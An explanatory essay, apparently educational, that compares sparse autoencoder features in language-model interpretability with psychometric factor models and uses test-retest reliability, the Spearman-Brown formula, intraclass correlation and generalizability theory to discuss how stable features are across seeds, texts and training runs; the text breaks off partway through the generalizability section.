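# Test-retest reliability and factor rotation as models for the stability of interpretability features

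## What factors and sparse autoencoder features are

Test-retest reliability and factor analysis both come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures abilities, traits and attitudes. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many observed variables, such as scores on a set of school tests, in terms of a smaller number of unobserved variables called factors. An analyst can usually rotate one set of factors into another that fits the data equally well, and psychologists have argued for about a century over which factors, if any, deserve a name.

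Interpretability researchers have a similar problem. Many of them use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a larger network's activity into components called features, which people can often label. Two SAEs can learn different features even if they differ only in their random starting values. How much the psychologists' tools can help depends on how similar SAEs are to factor models.

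### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, with one number for each neuron in the layer. A list of 512 activations is a vector in a 512-dimensional space. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to a mixture of things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The study's proposed explanation is superposition, which means that a network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. This can work if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any one token.

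On that view an activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, a vector of length 1. Each f is that feature's activation on the token, and nearly all activations are zero. The constant b is an offset. Nobody knows the directions or the activations beforehand, so the SAE has to learn both.

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in several senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four, including single neurons and the nodes of a circuit, and describes the SAE sense as dominant. In that sense, a feature is one direction in the dictionary, which is the full set of directions that an SAE learns.

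### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes one activation vector at a time. Its encoder subtracts the offset and multiplies the result by a matrix W, which yields one number per feature. A sparsifying step, σ, then sets most of these numbers to zero. What survives is the code, z, the list of feature activations for that token. The decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix, D, whose columns are the feature directions, and adds the offset back to get a reconstruction, x̂:

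z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Training the SAE adjusts W, D and b to reduce a loss over a very large number of activation vectors. The main part of the loss is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction, ‖x − x̂‖². The loss has no term for meaning, and people label the features after training by looking at the texts on which each one is active.

SAEs differ mostly in the sparsifying step. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) compares several designs. The baseline adds a second offset in the encoder and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its loss includes an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the activations, which pushes training towards codes with few and small entries. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest numbers and zeroes the rest. This sets the sparsity directly and avoids the L1 penalty's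 side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero, even those that should be large. Among other variants, BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

As a small example of TopK, suppose the activation space has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no offset, and that k is 1. For the activation vector (1.2, 1.7), the encoder gives 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08. The SAE keeps only the largest, so the code is (0, 0, 2.08) and the reconstruction is 2.08 × d₃ = (1.248, 1.664), which is close to the original. The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they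 are perpendicular. For d₂ and d₃ it is 0.8.

Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely and 131,072 in their largest, training on 8 billion activation vectors. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of random seeds, uses 16,384 features on the small model GPT-2 and keeps 64 of them per token, about 0.4 per cent.

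Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an SAE with infinitely many features, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a direction for each, but its dictionary would have no structure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats reconstruction and the recovery of underlying structure as separate outcomes. Researchers can check recovery directly in synthetic data, where they know the directions that generated the vectors, but not in a language model, where those directions are unknown.

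### The common factor model

Factor analysis starts from a table of people and scores. Suppose that several hundred students take five tests, and that the analyst rescales each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, variance being the average squared distance from the mean. Students who do well in vocabulary also tend to do well in reading. Correlation measures that tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The common factor model accounts for all such correlations at once:

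x = Λξ + ε

Here x is one student's list of five scores. The vector ξ (xi) holds the student's factor scores, the student's values on the unobserved factors. The matrix Λ (lambda) holds the loadings, the weights that link each factor to each test. Whatever is peculiar to a single test, including plain measurement error, goes into ε (epsilon). With two factors the loadings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

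| Test | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Word problems | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Geometry | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

An analyst would probably call factor 1 "verbal" and factor 2 "quantitative". For a student with factor scores of 1.5 and −0.5, the model predicts a word-problem score of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.45. If the student scores 0.8, the remaining 0.35 is ε. If the two factors are uncorrelated, they account for 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61 of the variance in word-problem scores across all students. The other 0.39 is the test's unique variance.

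The analyst sees neither the loadings nor the factor scores, only the correlations among the tests, and has to work backwards from those. The loadings above imply a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46 between vocabulary and word problems, but only 0.16 between vocabulary and arithmetic. In general the model implies the correlation matrix

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ (phi) holds the correlations among the factors and Ψ (psi) the unique variances. Fitting the model means finding loadings and unique variances that bring Σ close to the correlations in the data.

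*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) distinguishes two aims of factor analysis. One is to approximate the data in fewer dimensions, and the other is to find dimensions that each represent something scientifically meaningful, such as linguistic or logical-mathematical intelligence in exam data. Achieving the first does not guarantee the second. Likewise, a dictionary learned by an SAE may reconstruct activations well, but this does not guarantee that its features are meaningful.

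### Where the two models correspond

Peeters (2026) notes in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* that one can read the common factor model as a linear autoencoder. Extending that link to SAEs by analogy gives the following pairs.

| Role | Factor analysis | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst observes | Observed variables (tests) | Activation dimensions |
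| The cases | Persons | Tokens |
| What ties a hidden variable to the observed ones | A factor's column of loadings | A feature's decoder direction |
| The value of the hidden variables for one case | Factor scores | Code |
| What the hidden variables leave over | Unique variance | Reconstruction error |

The third and fourth rows follow from the equations x = Λξ + ε and x = Dz + b + error having the same form. However, factor analysts usually give every factor a variance of 1 and let the columns of loadings differ in length, whereas SAE researchers usually give every direction a length of 1 and let the activations differ in scale. Comparing directions by their cosine removes this difference because the cosine ignores length.

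The last row is the loosest match. The factor model gives each test its own unique variance, and in the standard version the unique parts of different tests do not correlate. Reconstruction error is whatever the SAE missed. It may well contain structure that many dimensions share, and the training loss does not forbid that. It is also not always small. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets aside the single direction of greatest variance and reports that standard TopK SAEs in nine language models leave between 12 per cent (Pythia-70M) and 32 per cent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the remaining variance unexplained.

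### Where the correspondence breaks

The most obvious difference between factor analysis and SAEs is the number of hidden variables. Factor analysis has fewer factors than observed variables, and Peeters assumes fewer than half as many. *Exercise 10 EFA of ability subtest scores*, a teaching exercise of typical scale, uses data from 215 people, and comparing them with random data suggests three factors. An SAE has more features than the activation space has dimensions, often many times more. This also distinguishes SAEs from the older use of autoencoders for compression, which *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) compares to principal component analysis (PCA), a method that summarises data by the few perpendicular directions along which they vary most.

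In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, PCA with a fixed set of 64 components left 54 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components for each token reduced that to 36 per cent, and a TopK SAE left 14 per cent. So part of the SAE's advantage comes from using different directions for different tokens, and much of the rest presumably comes from having many more directions to choose from.

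A large stock has a price. In the toy case above, the vector (1.2, 1.7) is close to 2.08 × d₃, but it is also exactly 1.2 × d₁ + 1.7 × d₂. With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write the same vector, and only the demand for sparsity favours one over another. The loadings of a factor model do not overlap in this way: within the space that the factors span, each point corresponds to one set of factor scores. (The unique part ε brings in an uncertainty of its own.)

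Factor scores and SAE feature activations also have very different distributions. Factor analysts usually assume that scores follow a normal distribution, with most people near the average, some well above or below it, and practically nobody at exactly zero. An SAE feature's activation is exactly zero on almost every token and, in the common variants, is never negative. Among the features that recurred in nearly every run of Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the average one was active on 0.44 per cent of tokens. This difference matters because the classical objection to rotated factors depends on normality.

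Then there is the way each field gets its values for individual cases. A factor score is an estimate. The model posits a true ξ for each student, and the analyst predicts it from the test scores, commonly with the linear formula

ξ̂ = ΦΛᵀ(ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ)⁻¹x

which Peeters describes as the best linear predictor. The prediction carries an error that the model itself quantifies. An SAE's code is the output of its encoder, and once training has stopped the same activation vector always gives the same code. That makes codes look more solid than factor scores. But the encoder is a shortcut too. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set it beside sparse coding, the older problem of finding, for a given dictionary and a given vector, the code with at most k active entries that reconstructs the vector best. That problem is computationally intractable in general,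 and an SAE replaces the search with one nearly linear calculation for all inputs. Its codes are therefore exact as outputs and only approximate as solutions.

Psychometricians sometimes use encoders as well. *Sparse Factor Autoencoders for Item Response Theory* presents a model that maps students' test responses to abilities through a learned linear operator, so it can score students who were not in the training data. Factor scores and SAE codes differ mainly in what they are supposed to approximate. In the factor model, a factor score approximates a definite value, the true ξ, even if nobody can observe it. The SAE is trained only to produce a sparse code that reconstructs its input well, and the claim that its features are real parts of the network's computation is a further hypothesis.

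### The question of repetition

A psychologist who finds a verbal factor in one group of students will want to know whether it reappears in the same students a month later or in students at another school. An SAE researcher can run a similar check by training again on the same activations with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, are guaranteed to produce approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. They treat this as a precondition for recovering any true set of features, since two runs that produce different features cannot both match the true set.

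When a feature does not reappear in a new SAE, the result is harder to interpret. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that the feature's direction may be missing from the new dictionary, or the new SAE may have divided the same region of activation space differently. Factor analysts know the second possibility well from rotation. In both fields, when a repeated analysis gives a different result, the first result may have been an accident of that run or one of several equally good descriptions of something real.

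## Test-retest reliability and what counts as a repeat for a feature

Two measurements of the same thing rarely agree exactly, and psychologists use classical test theory to estimate how much of the disagreement is due to chance. The theory goes back to a 1904 article by Charles Spearman. Traub notes in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* that it applies to any collection of objects, not only to people. In work on SAEs, the objects might be texts, each scored by a feature's activation, or whole SAEs, each scored by a benchmark result.

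### True scores and parallel measurements

The theory splits each observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average that a person would get over an endless series of repeated measurements. E is the error, the difference between one measurement and that average. A true score need not be correct, because a bias present in every repetition becomes part of T, as Revelle and Condon (2014) point out in *Reliability*. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high gives true scores that are two kilos too high.

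Because T is an average over repetitions, the errors average to zero for each person and do not correlate with T across people. The variances therefore add up, and reliability is the true share of the total:

var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Nobody can observe T. Spearman's way round this was to take two measurements, X₁ and X₂, that share the same true scores and have independent errors of equal variance. Psychologists call such measurements parallel. Their covariance, which is the correlation before division by the two standard deviations, is

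cov(T + E₁, T + E₂) = var(T)

since the terms that involve errors are all zero. Both measurements have the same standard deviation, so dividing by the two standard deviations means dividing by var(X). The correlation between two sets of observed scores is then var(T)/var(X), the reliability.

The observed correlation equals the reliability R when the errors are independent. If the errors correlate at c, the observed correlation is R + (1 − R)c, so a measurement with a reliability of 0.4 and an error correlation of 0.5 would appear to have a reliability of 0.7. William Brown, a psychologist in London, objected in 1910 that real errors are not random in the way Spearman needed. In Traub's account, Spearman replied that an investigator who finds correlated errors, for example because someone was ill during both tests, should design a better experiment.

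The standard deviation of the errors is called the standard error of measurement:

σ_E = σ_X √(1 − R)

Revelle and Condon give the example of trainee pilots whose flying scores have a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.5, so the standard error is about 14 points. The best tenth of the pilots average 75.6 on the first trial but only 62.8 on the second, because they ranked at the top partly by luck. Similarly, if a researcher searches thousands of SAE features for the one that best tracks some concept in one set of texts, that feature's score will probably drop on the next set.

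Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this kind of error directly by running the tests in SAEBench, the standard suite for SAEs, five times on one unchanged SAE with a different random seed for each evaluation. The spread of the five scores estimates the standard error. If two SAEs are scored once each, their scores must differ by more than 3.93 times that spread to be distinguished at the 95 per cent level. This threshold was 0.035 on a test that classifies texts from a single feature. On another test, which removes 50 features and checks whether only the intended classifier gets worse, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

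Reliability can be low even when the standard error is small, because it also depends on how much the objects differ. If they are nearly alike, the variance of their true scores, var(T), is small, and even slight noise can change their ranking. Chanin trained four close variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On nine of the metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed.

### What each estimate counts as error

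Different ways of getting a second measurement estimate slightly different things. Revelle and Condon's *Reliability from α to ω* divides the variance of a test score into four parts: a lasting trait, a passing state such as mood, specific variance that is stable but comes from the wording of the items, and random error. The three common reliability estimates treat these parts differently.

| Estimate | Second measurement | Counts as repeatable | Counts as error |
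|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | Same items, later | Trait, specific wording, some of the state if the gap is short | Changes of state, random error |
| Parallel forms, same sitting | Different items, same content | Trait, state | Specific wording, random error |
| Cronbach's alpha | None; compares items within one test | Trait, state | Specific wording, random error |

Cronbach's alpha is an internal-consistency estimate. For a test of n items it is

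α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total score)

When items rise and fall together, the total score varies more than it would if the items were unrelated, which raises alpha. Alpha uses data from one sitting, so it cannot show whether scores are stable over time. In Revelle and Condon's data, mood items had an alpha of 0.83 to 0.87, but their scores correlated only 0.36 to 0.39 over two days. A measure of impulsivity had the opposite pattern, with an alpha of 0.51 and a correlation of 0.70 over two to four weeks.

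### Averaging and attenuation

An unreliable measurement improves if one repeats it and averages the results. Over n parallel measurements the true parts add up in step, so the variance they contribute to the sum is n² var(T). Independent errors partly cancel and contribute only n var(E). Dividing the first by the total gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown published in the same journal issue in 1910:

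R_n = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

With a reliability of 0.40 for one measurement, the average of four has a reliability of 1.6/2.2 = 0.73. Reaching 0.90 would take 14.

Unreliability also hides relationships. If two quantities have a true correlation of ρ, and the reliabilities of their measurements are R_x and R_y, the observed correlation is

r = ρ √(R_x R_y)

Suppose a feature's activation, as a measure of a text's formality, has a reliability of 0.5, human ratings of formality have a reliability of 0.8, and the true correlation between the two is 0.9. Unreliable measurement weakens the observed correlation, an effect called attenuation, to 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.57, and a researcher may conclude that the feature is only loosely related to formality.

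Spearman used the formula in reverse to recover ρ from r. He corrected Karl Pearson's correlation between brothers' mental traits from 0.52 to 0.81. Pearson was furious, and objected among other things that the correction could produce correlations above 1. Spearman attributed such cases to sampling error and recommended setting them to 1. But an estimate of reliability that is too low still makes the corrected correlation too high. For a feature, the accuracy of the correction therefore depends on which kind of repeat was used to estimate reliability.

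### Retesting people and frozen networks

G. Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson argued in 1937 that retest correlations are too high because people remember the test, and that waiting longer between tests does not solve the problem because people develop at different rates in the meantime. The statistician Truman Kelley gave the example of a student asked to prove the Pythagorean theorem twice. On the second attempt the student may recall the first proof, which is a different mental task. Revelle and Condon cite some direct evidence of this effect, a finding that people who answer identical items twice in one session take only about 80 per cent as long the second time.

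A low retest correlation may mean that the test is poor or that the people have changed. How much change to expect depends on the trait. A group of Scots took an ability test at age 11 and again 69 years later, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.66. We would not expect scores on a mood questionnaire to correlate that strongly over the same interval, because mood changes more than ability.

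A frozen network's weights stay the same from one pass to the next, so it cannot remember the last test, improve with practice or mature. But that also removes nearly all the variation that a retest would measure. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied several kinds of psychometric reliability to saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of an image matters to a classifier. They left out test-retest reliability as irrelevant because both their methods and their model were deterministic. Retesting an SAE on the same text would likewise give an uninformative correlation of 1.

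*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends retesting language models that answer questionnaires, because random sampling of words, floating-point effects and unannounced model updates can all change the answers. Retesting is still needed at a sampling temperature of 0, which is meant to remove the randomness. Most of these causes don't apply to an SAE that runs on downloaded weights and fixed text, but rounding could still matter occasionally, for instance by switching a feature on or off when its activation is right at the threshold.

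### Four ways to repeat a feature

A researcher has to change something on purpose to learn anything from a repeat. Revelle and Condon ask the general question "Reliability over what?", which has at least four answers for SAE features.

| What changes | What stays the same | What the repeat tests |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The SAE and the base model | Whether the feature responds to the same kind of content in new text |
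| The SAE's seed | The base model and the SAE's training data | Whether training from another starting point finds the feature again |
| The SAE's training data | The base model and, ideally, the seed | Whether the feature depends on the particular sample of activations |
| The base model, retrained from scratch | The architecture and training recipe | Whether similar networks develop the same feature |

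Fresh text is the easiest option, and the closest to giving one test twice. But "fresh" can mean more text from the same source or text of another kind, and these can give very different results. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in maize trials. It uses a vector of 16 numbers to describe how 16 environmental conditions, such as heat and water supply, change the effect of a plant's genes on yield. Resampling the data within one context gave vectors with cosine similarities of 0.77 to 0.95. Between past years and the following year, over the transitions from 2020 to 2023, the similarities were only 0.01 to 0.36.

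The underlying genetic effect had higher split-half reliability in 2020 (0.80) than in 2019 (0.35), but its cosine with earlier years fell from 0.82 to 0.006, so noise alone does not explain the drop. Maize is very different from language models, and these vectors were not SAE features, but the result is still a reason not to treat a held-out slice of the same corpus as evidence about other genres. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) made the harder kind of comparison for SAEs by testing, on several different datasets, features related to whether a question is answerable.

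Retraining an SAE with a new seed tests its training as well as its output. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the model and data fixed and changed only the seed for the starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, different seeds shared only 30 per cent of the features, though the exact figure depends on the rule for matching features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, want papers to routinely report run-to-run consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

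A new seed can change different things in different studies. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed sets both the starting weights and the samples used for training and evaluation. The paper compares two seeds and describes its training runs as robust. Because both the weights and the samples changed, a disagreement between those runs would not have shown which was responsible. Separating their effects requires varying each in turn, and the intraclass correlation is one way to analyse the results.

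Runs can also share too much to count as independent repeats. Two SAEs may learn similar features just because they were trained on the same activations in the same order, or because they started from the same weights. In classical test theory, their errors are correlated, and their agreement overstates how well the features would replicate in a fully independent run. Paulo and Belrose's runs shared their training data, which should if anything have raised their agreement, so fully independent runs might agree on even less than 30 per cent.

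Retraining the base model changes the most. Unlike the other repeats, it produces a network that may use its neurons for different things, so the cosine between a direction in the old network and one in the new network has no clear meaning. A researcher could instead run both networks on the same texts and compare when the features are active. A feature may fail to reappear because the networks differ, even if the SAE is reliable, much as a low retest correlation can reflect real change in people.

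Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, define reliability as agreement with the ground truth, which psychologists would call validity. They use "stability" for sensitivity to random changes in the data or algorithm, which is closer to the psychometric idea of reliability. In a large study of tabular data, they found that interpretations were often less stable than the same models' predictions, and that predictive accuracy was not associated with stable interpretations. By analogy, good reconstruction by an SAE would be no evidence that its features will repeat.

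### Feature sensitivity

Psychologists use parallel forms to avoid the memory problem. Kelley's conditions for comparable tests included matching the items in difficulty and type without wording them so similarly that people carry their answers over. Researchers can write such forms for language models by rewording the items. *A validity-guided workflow* suggests trivial changes, such as replacing the answer labels "(A), (B)" with "1., 2.", to see whether the responses depend on the format.

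*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines an SAE feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its known examples. Reading the texts that activate a feature does not reveal which relevant texts it misses. For example, a feature that looks as if it detects harmful requests might respond to only some of them.

A feature's sensitivity is estimated from 15 examples that activate it, found by searching two million tokens of text. Ten are the examples with the strongest activations, and the other five come from a sample that favours stronger activations. Each example includes the ten tokens on either side of the activating one. GPT-4.1-mini receives the examples, without any description of the feature, and writes ten new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the fraction of those texts on which the feature activates.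 The description is left out because a bad one could itself cause a low score.

The method works only for some features. Tian and colleagues drop any feature that has fewer than 15 examples or that stays inactive on more than a tenth of its own examples after they are truncated. They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 2,061 remained after this filtering. Most of these scored well, but of 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

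With only ten texts per feature, some low scores must be due to chance. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the ten texts were independent, only about two features would score 0.5 or below, so chance alone cannot account for the 82 that did. But the texts are not fully independent, since all ten come from a single query, and a misleading set of examples could spoil the whole batch.

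Tian and colleagues used human raters, who did not know where each text came from, to check whether bad texts explained the failures. The raters judged 79 per cent of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it. So most of the failures seem to come from the features rather than the texts. The team also checked for copying, which is close to Kelley's worry about wording. A generated text shared a run of five or more tokens with a known example 3.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than two known examples did (3.7 per cent).

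Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features are active, and it also appeared across seven SAE designs. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" does not activate because a narrower one such as "algebra" activates instead. Larger SAEs presumably have more narrow features that can cause this. The filter complicates the comparison, though, because it removed 51 per cent of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79 per cent in the larger ones.

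Sensitivity is related to parallel-forms reliability but differs from it. A parallel-forms coefficient measures whether the differences between people, from low scorers to high scorers, persist across two forms of a test. Tian and colleagues use only texts that should activate the feature, and record whether it activates but not how strongly. A feature that was active on every text would have a perfect sensitivity of 1, but if its activation never varied, its parallel-forms reliability would be undefined because there would be no variance. To compute a parallel-forms coefficient, one would need paired texts ranging from irrelevant to highly relevant, and would then correlate the feature's activations across pairs.

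### Runs without a common true score

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averaging SAEs trained from different seeds will make scores more reliable if each run measures the same thing with independent error. For a feature that turns up in every run, one can match the copies, average their activations on each token and expect a more reliable score. But if only some runs contain the feature, there is no common true score T for the average to approach.

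Suppose that there are four runs, and that a feature's activation in any one of them has a reliability of 0.40, with a true variance of 0.4 and an error variance of 0.6. If all four contain the feature, the reliability of the average is 0.73, as before. Now suppose that only two of them do. The other two have, as their nearest match, a feature that responds to something unrelated, U, with the same variances. The sum over the four runs is

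2T + 2U + E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄

Its variance is 1.6 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 5.6. T accounts for 1.6 of this, or 29 per cent. The average of four runs is now a worse measure of T than a single run that contains the feature.

The overall coefficient could hide this. Cronbach's alpha for the four runs, treated as four items, is 0.38, which could easily be mistaken for a noisy measurement of a single thing. Revelle and Condon warn that alpha cannot distinguish a homogeneous test from a mixture of unrelated ones, and suggest looking at the different ways of splitting a test in half. In the example, putting both T runs in the same half gives a reliability of 0, while putting one in each half gives 0.57 after the Spearman-Brown correction. Revelle and Condon found a similar spread, from 0.42 to 0.81, for a 24-item extraversion scale, which fits the criticism that the scale combines sociability and impulsivity.

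Classical test theory defines a true score as the average over endless repetitions. The average activation of a feature's nearest matches could be called a true score in this sense, because it would converge with enough runs. But it would blend whatever features those runs produced, and might not correspond to a feature in any of them. The formula assumes repeated measurements of one quantity and cannot establish that the quantity is the same.

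For SAEs, it therefore makes sense to ask first how often a feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. This probability is a proportion of runs, not a share of variance, so the Spearman-Brown formula does not apply to it. Training more SAEs makes the estimate more precise but does not make the feature more likely to reappear.

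## Intraclass correlation and the sources of variation in feature scores

Classical test theory puts everything that changes between two measurements into a single error term. For an SAE feature, that term could combine the effects of the choice of example texts, the model that describes the feature and the wording of the description. Psychologists use the intraclass correlation (ICC) to compare the differences between objects with the differences between repeated measurements of each object. Generalizability theory extends this to separate several sources of error.

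### Shifts that Pearson correlation misses

Suppose that a researcher gives four features an interpretability score, and repeats the scoring with three random draws of example texts (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

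Each feature's score drops by 0.1 from one draw to the next. The Pearson correlation between any two draws is still 1, because Pearson's formula removes each draw's mean and standard deviation. The drop doesn't matter if the researcher only wants the two highest-scoring features. But if the researcher keeps every feature that scores at least 0.7, two features pass on draw 1 and only one passes on draw 3.

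An ICC is a ratio of mean squares, which are variances scaled so that one can compare them. For n features and k draws there are four:

- MS_F is k times the variance of the feature means, here 3 × 0.0667 = 0.2.
- MS_D is n times the variance of the draw means, here 4 × 0.01 = 0.04.
- MS_W is the average variance of a single feature's scores across draws, here 0.01.
- MS_E measures what remains after subtracting both the feature means and the draw means, here 0.

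If the draws add nothing but random noise, MS_W estimates the noise variance, and MS_F estimates the noise variance plus k times the true variance between features. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that putting these estimates into the definition of reliability gives the oldest form of the coefficient, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

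ICC(1,1) = (MS_F − MS_W) / (MS_F + (k − 1)MS_W)

Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss listed two further forms beside it in 1979:

ICC(2,1) = (MS_F − MS_E) / (MS_F + (k − 1)MS_E + k(MS_D − MS_E)/n)

ICC(3,1) = (MS_F − MS_E) / (MS_F + (k − 1)MS_E)

The final 1 in each name means the coefficient describes a single measurement, not an average of several. In 1996 Kenneth McGraw and S. P. Wong renamed ICC(2,1) the absolute agreement form and ICC(3,1) the consistency form. For the table, ICC(1,1) is 0.19/0.22 = 0.86, ICC(2,1) is 0.2/0.23 = 0.87 and ICC(3,1) is 1.

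ICC(1,1) suits a study in which every feature gets its own random texts, so that draw 1 for one feature has no connection to draw 1 for another. ICC(2,1) suits a study that tests all features under the same conditions and in which the scores themselves must agree, for example because they are compared with a fixed pass mark. ICC(3,1) excludes shifts that affect all features equally, so it suits a researcher who only compares features within one condition. It is still stricter than Pearson correlation, because it falls if the scores are more spread out in one draw than in another.

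Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018) report in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* that specialists disagree on which form to use for retests. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1). If the three are nearly equal, there is no systematic shift and ICC(1,1) is sufficient. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), there is a shift and ICC(1,1) is misleading, so they recommend reporting the other two.

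### Features that hardly differ

Now suppose the four features have means of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, with the same shifts between draws as before. MS_F falls from 0.2 to 0.002 and nothing else changes.

| Feature means | ICC(1,1) | ICC(2,1) | ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47 | −0.36 | 0.06 | 1 |

Each score still moves by 0.1 per draw, but ICC(2,1) drops to 0.06 because the features are now nearly alike. Statisticians call this range restriction. ICC(1,1) becomes negative, which can happen when scores vary more within features than between them. The order of the features never changes, so a negative ICC(1,1) does not mean that their ranking is unstable.

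*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes a consequence of range restriction in experimental psychology. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. Every laboratory in one large replication project reproduced this effect. But nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, so the task is a poor way to rank people. Experimenters would call the effect reliable because people differ so little, but that lack of variation also tends to make its retest reliability low.

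*Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) describes tasks redesigned to make people process the conflicting information. These tasks measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials. For features, a low ICC could likewise mean that the scores are noisy, that the features are about equally interpretable, or that the test is not sensitive enough to distinguish them. Reporting the standard deviation of the noise alongside the ICC helps to tell noisy scores from similar ones.

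### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to split measurement error by source. Each source, such as the rater or the task, is called a facet, and the analysis estimates a variance component for each facet and each combination of facets. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applied it to essay marking. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote four pieces, and two human raters and seven language models marked all 120. Because every rater marked every piece, the analysis can distinguish a rater who is harsh to everyone from one who disagrees with the others about particular students. The human raters were more reliable than the models overall, and combining human and AI marks improved reliability.

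Suppose that features are the objects, and that the facets are the draw of texts and the explainer, the language model that writes a description of each feature. A score then splits into

score = overall mean + feature + draw + explainer + feature×draw + feature×explainer + draw×explainer + residual

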